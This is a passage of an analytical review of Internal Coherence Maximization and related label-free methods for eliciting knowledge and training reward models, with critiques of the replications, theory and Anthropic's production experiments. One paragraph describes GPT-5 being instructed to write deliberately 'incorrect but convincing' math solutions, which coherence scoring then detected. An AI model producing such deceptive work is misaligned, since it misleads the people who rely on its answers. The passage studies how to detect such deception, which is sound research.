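A third task came closer to the situation that weak-to-strong research studies, in which people are less capable than the model. Given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, did the same task. They were right on 60% of 100 test examples and on only 53.8% of the 48 examples that supplied the human training labels. ICM and golden labels both reached about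 80%. Prompting the model with the human labels did much worse, which is unsurprising because those labels were barely more accurate than chance.

This is the paper's best evidence that a model can do better without human labels than with bad ones, but it is limited evidence about superhuman abilities in general. The model presumably learned how men and women write from large amounts of text whose authors' gender was clear, and "written by a man" is a concept that needs no explanation. The OpenAI researchers who ran the 2023 experiments worried about knowledge that appears nowhere in human writing, which this task does not test.

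### Memorized benchmarks

GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, so the Llama models might have seen them in pretraining. If so, ICM could be recovering memorized answers. Wen and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no access to the pretraining data, but they give four reasons to worry less.

- The base models scored close to chance when asked directly.
- The researchers had turned the datasets into True-or-False tasks, which differ from the published form.
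- They used Llama models. Earlier work had found signs of serious leakage in Qwen models, whose benchmark scores rose even when they trained on random rewards, but not in Llama.
- ICM also worked on Anthropic's production data, which was not in the pretraining data of the Claude model they used.

The first argument is weak. ICM's own results show that direct prompting brings out far less than these models have learned, so a low score doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues note that a stray space at the end of the prompts may also have lowered the direct scores. The second argument is only a little better, since a model that had memorized the answer to a math problem could use it to judge a proposed solution. The last argument is strong but concerns a different dataset.

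Memorization would affect the comparison with golden labels less than the absolute scores, because both methods use the same model. It would still make golden labels too easy for ICM to match, since a model that has already seen the answers has little left to learn from them. The Alpaca results are evidence against memorization on that benchmark, because a model that had memorized the test labels should have scored far above the 68.0% that ICM reached.

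### Preferences on Alpaca

Alpaca was the only one of these benchmarks that tested a reward model. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples and tested it on 933.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53.0 |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 65.2 |
| Training on human labels | 65.5 |
| Training on ICM labels | 68.0 |

ICM did better than crowdsourced human labels by 2.5 points. Each of those labels was one annotator's quick judgment of a pair, while the test labels are the majority vote of four annotators.

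To collect preference data of this kind for *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues showed crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two answers to the same instruction and asked which one they preferred. Of 34 applicants, they kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices on more than 70% of a 25-question test. Both answers came from the same small model, so many of the pairs were probably close calls.

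The same group published about 650 comparisons with four human labels each, as part of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Wen and colleagues don't name their test set, but it was probably drawn from this data. If so, the benchmark's own figures give a sense of scale:

- Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the majority on 62.2% of pairs.
- A single annotator agrees with the majority of the other three on 65.7%.
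- The best automatic annotator in the benchmark's main comparison, a prompted GPT-4, reaches 69.2%.

The useful part of the scale is thus only a few points wide. The model trained on human labels did about as well as one of the annotators, and the model trained on ICM labels did slightly better than one. They beat a rule that looks only at length by 3 and 6 points, respectively. But ICM has no specific safeguard against length bias. "The longer answer is better" is a coherent rule that a model could easily learn from examples, so labels that follow it would score well. The 68.0% suggests that ICM found something better than this rule, but what it found could still include a preference for length.

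The 2.5-point advantage is also statistically uncertain. If the 933 test examples are independent, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.5 points. If the test set instead contains both directions of each comparison, it has only about 470 different pairs, and the error is about 2.2 points. Averaging over several training runs, as the researchers did, doesn't reduce this error because every run uses the same test set. We can be fairly confident that ICM labels were about as good as one crowdworker's judgments, and they were probably somewhat better.

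The comparison with CCS is clearer, since CCS scored close to chance on these preferences and ICM scored 15 points higher. Much of ICM's advantage may come from letting the model read examples in a prompt, rather than from mutual predictability being a better objective than the CCS loss. Shrivastava and colleagues compared CCS with a probe that applied ICM's idea to hidden states, and the two did about equally well on a few simple datasets.

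### What the method depends on

Wen and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method to see what mattered. They first tested whether any reasonably accurate labels would work as well as golden labels on these benchmarks. They compared the ICM labels with equally accurate labels that had randomly placed errors, using each set as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels always gave substantially better results.

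This may seem odd, because random errors usually do less harm than systematic ones. The researchers suspect that ICM labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If ICM mislabels an example, the model would probably also have got it wrong after training on golden labels, so the error does little harm. A random error is as likely to fall on an easy example as a hard one, and an error on an easy example contradicts something the model had right and makes the rule harder to recognize. The same reasoning suggests that ICM cannot correct a mistaken concept the model already has.

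On TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model, ICM had about the same average accuracy whether it started with eight random labels or eight correct ones, though accuracy varied slightly more between runs with random labels. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell moderately.

On TruthfulQA, ICM was moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about equal with the 70-billion-parameter one. This is to be expected of a method that can only bring out what a model already knows, and it is encouraging for using ICM on more capable models.

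The most important ablation for reward modeling removed the consistency rules. TruthfulQA results got only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every claim the same label, as in the last row of the example above. Wen and colleagues still regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. They argue that removing the consistency rules often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged and mainly makes a collapse more likely. That may be true in general, but a method that almost always collapses on preferences can't usefully train a reward model, so reward modeling needs both parts. People who later tried to reproduce ICM have attributed more of its success to consistency. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement of the method, a researcher supervising follow-up experiments said he or she increasingly doubted that mutual predictability is essential.

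### A preference the model cannot guess

The researchers also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who especially likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the preferred one. The Llama model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better.

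Internal coherence maximization (ICM) did no better than guessing when the labels depended on a preference for poems that mention the sun. The preference was easy to describe and perfectly consistent, and labels based on it would probably have been highly predictable from one another. But the concept was not salient to the model, and nothing in the task indicated it. The search starts from random labels and the words "better poem" and moves toward whatever the model already associates with good poetry, which does not include mentioning the sun.

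If the instruction had mentioned the sun, ICM would very likely have succeeded, because a language model can easily check whether a poem contains a word. The failure shows that ICM depends on how the task is described. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method still needs human input. They suggest combining it with a constitution, a list of principles for how a chatbot should behave. People would write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended, and ICM would label which of two answers better follows a given principle.

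This would work only for preferences that people can put into words. Preference pairs are most useful for the preferences that people can express only by choosing between examples, and helpfulness and harmlessness are partly of this kind. A base model's general idea of both was enough to match a crowdworker on Alpaca. But a company's annotators also follow detailed guidelines about when to refuse a request or how to answer a political question, and a model may have no way to infer these from the phrase "more helpful and harmless".

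### Why ICM has no PGR

These results have no PGR to compare with the 10% that OpenAI found for reward models in 2023, because PGR measures a student's gain over its weak supervisor and ICM has no weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues describe label-free elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the weak supervision is ignored.

If the base model's accuracy when asked directly replaced the supervisor's, ICM would have recovered 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. These figures measure something easier than those in the 2023 study, which were all far lower. The weak supervisors in that study had trained on correct labels for the task, whereas a base model asked directly has seen no examples and may fail mainly because it doesn't understand what to do. On GSM8K it scored 48%, slightly worse than a coin flip. Most of the 30-point gap may come from this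 confusion, in which case any method that gets the model to understand the question will have a high PGR.

For Alpaca, the annotators could be treated as the weak supervisors. If the AlpacaEval figures apply, a single annotator is right on 65.7% of pairs and the model trained on such labels is right on 65.5%, so the model gained nothing over its supervisors, while ICM gained 2.3 points. Calculating a PGR would also require a strong ceiling, and the Alpaca training set has no labels good enough to measure one.

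## Replications, ablations and theory of coherence methods

If base models do badly on these benchmarks mainly because they don't understand the question, methods much simpler than ICM should do almost as well. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in January 2026. One of them, Fabien Roger, is also a coauthor of the ICM paper. They used the same datasets and Llama base models, and listed five things that might explain ICM's success:

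- The prompt contains labeled examples, which may help even if the labels are random.
- The model's earlier predictions become examples for later ones, a technique called bootstrapping.
- The search may label easy examples first and then use them to label hard ones.
- The labels cannot contradict each other.
- The search looks for labels that are predictable from one another.

They used the first four to build methods that need little compute. None of these methods directly optimizes mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may increase it because the model chooses each new label to fit the examples already in the prompt.

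### Prompts with random labels

The simplest method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few labeled examples in the prompt. The researchers picked examples at random, then randomly labeled half of them True and half False. These labels contain no information about the right answers, so any improvement must come from something else, such as the examples showing what the task looks like.

On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model to within 1 point of its accuracy with golden examples. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, while golden examples raised it by about 17 points, to about 68%. Random labels also added about 13 points on TruthfulQA, but they made the model less accurate at guessing an author's gender.

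Across the three main benchmarks, prompts with two random examples recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many golden examples. Fine-tuning on labels produced this way recovered 62 to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. By the same measure, ICM recovered 96% on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA, which is less impressive given that random labels can recover much of the gap.

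The finding that even fully random labels work on Alpaca is hard to reconcile with one of ICM's ablations, in which Wen and colleagues found that ICM labels worked much better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random errors. The number of examples may explain the difference. A model might ignore one wrong label but learn the wrong rule from 160 examples with many wrong labels.

### Consistency and bootstrapping

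The second low-compute method only removes contradictions. For each Alpaca pair, the model scores the claim that A is better and the claim that B is better. The claim with the higher score is labeled True and the other False. If the scores were 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, labeling every score above zero as True would make both claims True. Comparing the scores instead cancels out the model's general tendency to answer "True" and leaves its slight preference for A.

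The researchers applied this rule to training labels only, since at test time a model may have just one answer to judge. They labeled 512 examples, fine-tuned the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and went through the training set three times. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels, even though the prompts contained no examples. It worked less well on TruthfulQA.

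Bootstrapping has three steps in the version they used for prompting:

1. Ask the model directly about a random subset of the training data.
2. Put eight of its answers into a prompt, half of them True and half False, and have it label another subset.
3. Put 128 of the new labels into a prompt and test the model.

More rounds or more examples added at most 1 or 2 points. On GSM8K, the model did not improve much until after both rounds of labeling. There was little room for improvement on Alpaca, since random labels were already about as good as golden ones.

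Confident bootstrapping keeps only the model's most confident predictions, the top 64 True and top 64 False labels out of 512. It helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after two rounds it was hardly better than ordinary bootstrapping. Labeling easy examples first therefore doesn't seem to matter much.

The best combination was bootstrapping with contradictions removed after every round. It recovered 83 to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91 to 99% in fine-tuning, so ICM's compute-intensive search seems unnecessary on these benchmarks. For this reason, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used bootstrapping instead of ICM when they moved on to harder datasets in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

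### The attempt to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues compared their methods with ICM's published scores because they could not reproduce those scores. When they ran the official code on a batch of 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. With so few examples, 46% is not clearly different from guessing. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. ICM's developers confirmed that they had used the same settings, and other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

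Stopping ICM at its 75% peak would require correct labels to find that peak, as with early stopping in the 2023 study. ICM's own score can't replace them, because the search already uses it to decide which labels to accept. A rule such as "stop after 100 labels" would have to be tuned on another dataset and might not carry over. A few dozen correct labels would be enough to notice a fall from 75% to 46%, but then the method would no longer be label-free. Those labels might not exist for the tasks ICM is meant for, which are ones that people can't judge.

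The researchers also found that the original prompts mistakenly ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends in a space is unusual for them, except before a number. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with a space added it wrote "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved direct prompting slightly and random few-shot prompting more. The published ICM scores come from the flawed prompts, so comparing them with the methods that use less compute may put ICM at a disadvantage.

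On TruthfulQA, the consistency rules taken from the answer key may have helped ICM in a second way. If the rules require the same label for the claims that London, Rome and Moscow are each the biggest city of a certain kind, labeling them all True produces an obviously contradictory prompt. Such a prompt may be less predictable to the model, which would push the search toward False, the correct label. Shrivastava and colleagues kept these rules to make their results comparable, so their own consistency results on TruthfulQA have the same problem.

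Compute is another obstacle. Labeling n examples takes at least n²/2 predictions, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 2.1 million for 2,048. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 GPUs. Bootstrapping, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

None of this means the original results were wrong. The ICM coauthor's replication with separate code is good evidence that the idea works, but it doesn't show that the released code works reliably. The ICM team does not seem to have published an explanation of the collapse. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement, another researcher who was replicating the project attributed the results partly to consistency and partly to words in the prompt such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", which specify what the model should look for.

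### Larger training sets

All these comparisons use about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, models fine-tuned on golden labels improved by about 10 points. The low-compute methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance, instead of letting the model relabel the data as it trained, prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still didn't help.

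The researchers argue that a long training run teaches the model new things, while label-free methods only bring out what it already knows. The share of the gap recovered therefore depends on how much data the golden model is trained on. For example, if direct prompting scores 50%, a label-free method 69% and training on golden labels 70%, the label-free method has recovered 95% of the gap. If more data raises the golden score to 80%, the same method has recovered only 63%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger datasets, but it may well have the same limit. This matters for reward models, which companies often train on far more than 2,000 comparisons.

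### ICM on moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had more success with ICM. They tested it with four open base models on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. A typical claim is that quitting a job with no notice is polite. ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, though the paper describes the human-label comparison as starting from chat models instead of base models.

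ICM's gains varied by type of judgment. It raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions from another benchmark, ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two events is more pleasant.

The paper also reports that ICM reduced social bias. The models judged statements about whether different groups of people have particular human rights, and ICM made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. This test suits ICM unusually well because the correct label depends only on the right in question, not the group, which favors a method that looks for one rule across the whole dataset.

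The experiment most relevant here trained a reward model on Norm Bank, in four steps:

1. Label 4,000 examples with ICM.
2. Train a first reward model, based on Mistral, on these labels.
3. Use it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples.
4. Train the final reward model on all the labels.

The final model was right on 71.3 to 75.4% of held-out judgments. Alizadeh and colleagues write that this "closely approaches" the accuracy of a reward model trained with human labels, but they show that model's accuracy only in a chart. They say they used the same process for both models. If so, the comparison model learned from only 4,000 human labels, even though Norm Bank has human labels for every example. Training on all of them might have produced a considerably better model, given how much models trained on golden labels improve with larger datasets.

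They then used each reward model to train a chatbot for 10,000 episodes. The chatbot trained without human labels won 71.7% of direct comparisons with the other one. This is surprising because its reward model was slightly less accurate, and the paper does not explain who or what judged the comparisons. The results section of the conference proceedings version omits the reward model experiment. The experiment is weak evidence that ICM can replace human preference labels, and its data concern moral claims, not the quality of chatbot answers.

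### Coherence as description length

It is not obvious why a model should become more accurate by agreeing with itself. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, all earlier questions and answers),

where yₙ is the answer to question xₙ. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Contradictions need no separate penalty, because "A is better" and "B is better" are two possible answers to one question, and the set contains only one answer to each.

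In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it, and split evenly between mustard and something else for burgers, and between ketchup and something else for fries. Asked about each food separately, a model would guess mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, since each has a probability of 35% and mayonnaise only 30%. But each of those pairs, such as mustard with ketchup, has a probability of only 17.5%, so the most probable pair is mayonnaise on both. Considering the answers together therefore gives a better guess about what one person puts on both foods.

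ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because it is based on predicting each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. If only 2% of people used mayonnaise on both foods, one of the other pairs would score highest on coherence, but mayonnaise would still score highest on mutual predictability, since either answer perfectly predicts the other. Mutual predictability doesn't account for how unlikely a combination is to begin with. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures nearly agree on large datasets, where a few more examples hardly change the model's predictions.

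In information theory, an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a set of answers with coherence χ takes about −χ bits to write down. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits, and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.51. Maximizing coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description in a code based on the model's probabilities.

Short descriptions help with generalization. If a set of answers takes B bits to describe and we check it against N randomly chosen correct labels, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

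√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which must be a mistake, since it would make the bound tighter the more certainty one demands. With 1,000 labels and 95% certainty, the bound is 15 percentage points for a 20-bit description and 45 points for a 200-bit one. Simple rules are less likely to fit the labels by luck.

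However, this result needs correct labels, and ICM has none (N = 0), so it has no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has already learned from so much human text that its expectations contain the missing supervision. They conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is then equivalent to fitting labels and keeping the description short, provided the number of unlabeled questions is right. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof.

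In their main theorem, they prove that among methods that favor short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring description length with the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generated the correct answers. This is a reason to use a good pretrained model, but the theorem holds only when δ is extremely small. For a 200-bit description, δ has to be far below 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is already less than one in 10⁶⁰. With δ that small, the guaranteed accuracy is below zero unless there are many thousands of labels. The theory also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect their total probability, which is true of ideal Bayesian reasoning but only approximately true of language models.

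They propose finding coherent answers with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it given all the other current answers. The more coherent a set of answers is, the more often the sampler visits it in the long run. They present debate as a special case with two questions, one asking for arguments in favor of a claim and the other for arguments against it. But this leaves out the judge, whose mistakes were the main problem in the debate experiments. The proof also doesn't fit their version of debate, in which both sides reply at the same time to the previous round. The two final arguments then respond to earlier arguments and not to each other, so they need not be coherent as a pair, a problem that taking turns would fix.

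### When coherence should fail

The theory predicts failure when the correct answers take many bits to describe. This happens when a task has little to do with what the model has learned, and the guarantee then becomes uninformative. Qiu and colleagues also warn about small differences between the model's predictions and what people want. These differences should reduce accuracy only slightly, but strong optimization could magnify them and cause serious misalignment.

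One objection to coherence methods is that a false belief system can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues answer that most such systems contradict what the model learned in pretraining and so score badly, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their answer is reasonable for conspiracy theories but less so for preferences, because no fact contradicts a rule such as "longer answers are better".

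A rough calculation shows how large the problem could be. If a model assigns 80% probability to each correct preference label, a thousand of them take 322 bits to describe. If the labels instead always favor the longer answer, and the model learns the pattern after 20 examples at one bit each and predicts the rest with 99% probability, a thousand labels take only about 34 bits. The length-based labels score much better on this measure because they follow an exact rule, unlike human preferences. ICM may avoid such rules in practice because its search starts from the model's understanding of "more helpful", but a more thorough search for coherence could make the results worse.

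Experiments offer some support for both the theory and the worry. In one, a very small Qwen model read sets of about five related math solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately "incorrect but convincing". The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But reading the solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more, so coherence detected deception that separate scoring missed. GPT-5 was explicitly told to write the deceptive solutions, so it is unclear whether coherence would also detect deception that arises in other ways.

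In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones, and Gibbs sampling made the answers more coherent over 2,048 rounds. The science answers took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model ended up describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, but it clearly shows answers becoming more alike without becoming better. The researcher who commented on the ICM announcement saw something similar with a set of everyday moral dilemmas. According to the model's explanation, the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty, a coherent distinction but not one between right and wrong.

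Qiu and colleagues also tried coherence optimization on grade-school math with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Each run's best round averaged 45.9% and usually came about halfway through. Part of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy measurements inflates the result, but they also report that unmodified sampling sometimes collapsed. They made it more stable by drawing half of the new answers using the original prompt. When too much optimization makes the answers worse, they recommend stopping once accuracy starts to decline, which again requires correct labels.

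## Label-free reward models on production data

Most tests of ICM used about 2,000 short public examples. A company that trains a chatbot has far more preference pairs, often with long answers, and its annotators follow detailed guidelines. Wen and colleagues tried ICM on Anthropic's own preference data and trained chatbots against the resulting reward models. They published two versions of this experiment, reporting in June 2025 that label-free training outperformed human supervision and in January 2026 that it matched human supervision on average.

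### The June 2025 experiment

The data were nearly 400,000 preference examples that Anthropic had used to train its released models. ICM labeled 6,000 of them. Wen and colleagues trained a first reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the full set. About 98.5% of the labels therefore came from the first reward model rather than from ICM's search. Alizadeh and colleagues later followed the same procedure with moral judgments.

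The label-free reward model, built on Claude 3 Haiku, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, while its counterpart trained on production-grade human labels scored 72.2%. With about 3,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the difference is probably real. But both scores are low compared with the 89.0 that the best model had reached in 2024. RewardBench's standard for a good answer may also differ from Anthropic's guidelines. A reward model that learned those guidelines well could lose points wherever the two differ, and only the human-supervised model could have learned them.

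The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against the other one. In their Anthropic blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues presented this as the first demonstration that label-free training can match or exceed human supervision for general-purpose assistants.

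The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons against the same human-supervised baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the label-free assistant's 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points over the baseline, and the released model's 92% to a lead of 2.44. If the formula holds for these assistants, the released model would beat the label-free one about 88% of the time. The released model's training differed in more than its labels, so this gap doesn't measure the value of human labels. But it does show that the baseline was far from the best assistant Anthropic could make with human supervision, so beating it by 0.41 points is a modest achievement.

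### A version of ICM for long inputs

ICM's search puts all the labeled examples into one prompt. Production examples can be thousands of tokens long, and 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would need a prompt of 10 million tokens. The search also labels only one example at a time. For the January 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the search with a scalable variant that fine-tunes the model on the labeled examples instead of putting them in a prompt.

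1. The base model labels every claim without seeing any examples.
2. A consistency fix removes contradictions. In each group of related claims, the method keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it.
3. The method divides the data at random into several parts, called folds. Claims that could contradict each other always go into the same fold.
4. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold.
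5. It applies the consistency fix to the new labels, puts the folds back together, and fine-tunes the model on the full set. Then it returns to step 3 for another round.

For two opposite claims, the consistency fix always gives the same result as Shrivastava and colleagues' rule, which marks the higher-scoring claim as True.

Step 4 replaces mutual predictability. The original method predicts each label from all the others, which would require a separate fine-tuned model for every label. Holding out a whole fold lets one model predict hundreds of labels. With 5,000 claims and ten folds, a round takes ten fine-tuning runs on 4,500 claims each, one more on the full set, and 5,000 predictions. The original search would need at least 12.5 million predictions. Opposite claims stay in the same fold because a model trained on "A is better than B" could otherwise label "B is better than A" by logic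 alone, without judging which answer is good.

The variant lacks much of what defined ICM, since it never calculates the score that the original search is designed to raise and never rejects a change. It is close to bootstrapping with contradictions removed, which Shrivastava and colleagues found to work about as well as ICM on public benchmarks. The January results are therefore evidence for training a model repeatedly on its own consistent labels, but provide little evidence about ICM's search.

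Two details of the scalable variant are puzzling. The first is that it starts from the model's unaided guesses for the whole dataset, even though the original search often got stuck when it started that way. Relabeling a whole fold at once may make it easier to leave a bad starting point, or Claude 4 Sonnet's first guesses may be better than those of the Llama models. The second is in step 5. In the published pseudocode, each round begins with a model that has already trained on every label from the round before. From the second round on, the copy that relabels a fold could then repeat that fold's old labels from memory, which would defeat the purpose of holding them out. The actual code may restart from the base model each time.

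### The January 2026 experiment

Wen and colleagues used the scalable variant to label 5,000 preference pairs with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The only description of the task was the claim that one output "is more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They fine-tuned the same base model on these labels to produce a reward model, and trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels.

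Each reward model then trained an assistant for 250,000 episodes on a mix of math, code and instruction-following tasks. Both assistants answered the prompts in RewardBench, and another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored their answers. These scores can't be compared with ordinary RewardBench scores, which are accuracies.

The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the label-free one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on math and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. This is plausible because an annotator with enough time can check a calculation, while the model may mislabel a wrong solution that looks right.

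Each reward model is better than the other in two categories, so their equal average depends on how much weight each category gets. A company that mainly sells a coding assistant would not regard them as equivalent.

The January comparison was also smaller. Its human-supervised reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs, about an eightieth of the number in the June dataset. The labels were of production quality, but there were far fewer of them than in a production dataset. The experiment therefore shows how training without human labels compares with training on a few thousand good ones.

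### Accuracy of the reward models

An appendix to the January version gives the reward models' own accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers trained these models from two generations of Claude, on sets of 512 and 5,000 pairs.

| Base model | Label-free, 512 pairs | Label-free, 5,000 pairs | 5,000 label-free pairs compared with 512 human labels | 5,000 label-free pairs compared with 5,000 human labels |
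|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 | Label-free better by 15.2% | Label-free slightly better |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 | Label-free better by 6% | Human labels better |

The comparison with 512 human labels matters for tasks where expert judgments are too expensive to collect in large numbers. Unlabeled pairs cost little, so the label-free method can fairly use ten times as many. But the larger number of pairs seems to account for most of its lead with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper does not specify whether the 6% difference is absolute or relative, so the model trained on 512 human labels scored either 0.73 or about 0.75, while the label-free model trained on 512 pairs scored 0.74. With equal amounts of data, ICM's labels were about as useful to Claude 4 Sonnet as Anthropic's production-grade labels. This may be the most impressive result in the study, because ICM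 uses no human preference labels.

That result did not hold with 5,000 pairs, where the human-supervised Claude 4 Sonnet model was better on average. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of the test, one with chat pairs and one with math pairs. Most of the reward models were close to chance there, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached an accuracy of 0.66. It evidently learned something from the human labels that it did not learn from its own.

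These results also help explain why the conclusion changed. Label-free training did slightly better in the June experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, and in January with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Human labels did better only with Claude 4 Sonnet. Both conclusions could therefore be correct for the models they describe.

Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to win once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. They argue that label-free accuracy rises with the model's ability, while human labels stay only as good as the people who write them. In the table, label-free accuracy did rise by 10 or 11 points from the weaker model to the stronger one. But accuracy with 5,000 human labels must have risen even more, because it went from slightly below label-free accuracy to above it. So a more capable model seems to learn more from good labels too. The prediction could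 still hold for tasks that people label poorly, such as guessing an author's gender. For ordinary chatbot preferences, these results are evidence against it, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### How unequal reward models can train equal assistants

Other experiments suggest that it is common for a less accurate reward model to produce an equally good assistant, as happened here. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot against 17 reward models. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The weakest reward models produced worse results, but every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the chatbot to a similar level, about the 60.3 that DPO had reached with the same preference data. Like both of Anthropic's reward models, these all had the same origin as the chatbot and had been trained on similar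 prompts.

Accuracy mattered much more for picking the best of 16 finished answers. In that test, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. If Anthropic's researchers had compared their two reward models this way, the human-supervised one would probably have had a visible advantage.

The plateau makes the match between the assistants less informative. If reinforcement learning gives similar results with any decent reward model, the match shows only that both reward models were decent, not that label-free training works as well as training on human labels. The accuracies in the appendix suggest that it works less well with 5,000 pairs.

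Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a chatbot is likely to write. If V is the variance of those scores, averaged over the prompts, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), other things being equal. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001, and one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16. Both rank the answers correctly, but the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first model.

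They tested this on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. One reward model they trained with ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. It improved the chatbot more slowly than reward models that were right on only 59 to 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own answers. Across all the reward models, the true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.40 with accuracy.

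This could also explain why Wen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the assistant learned faster against the label-free reward model, for instance 2.5 times as fast on ordinary and hard chat prompts. Labels that a model produces itself match how it already rates answers, so it may learn to predict them more confidently and score answers further apart. Human labels include close calls on which annotators disagree, and these push the scores together. The study does not report the variance of either model's scores, so this explanation is a guess.

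The result on hard chat is also odd because hard chat is one of the two areas where the human-supervised reward model was clearly more accurate. But some of the rejected answers in those pairs answer a slightly different question from the one asked. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet would rarely make this mistake, so a reward model that missed it would do little harm in training. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers could differ considerably from its accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. Their most accurate reward model on the benchmark's answers, apart from those built to be perfect, was the least accurate on the chatbot's.

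### The judge

The judge in both versions of the experiment was another of Anthropic's reward models. The June version used a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model, and the January version used a Claude 4 Opus reward model. No people compared the assistants' answers. The judge also scored answers to math and code prompts, although many of these can be checked with answer keys or test programs.

Anthropic's production reward models were presumably trained on human labels much like those used for the human-supervised reward model. A judge trained this way should favor the assistant trained on similar labels, which makes the label-free assistant's performance more impressive. It would also have favored the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, so part of that model's 92% win rate may reflect training toward responses the judge scores highly.

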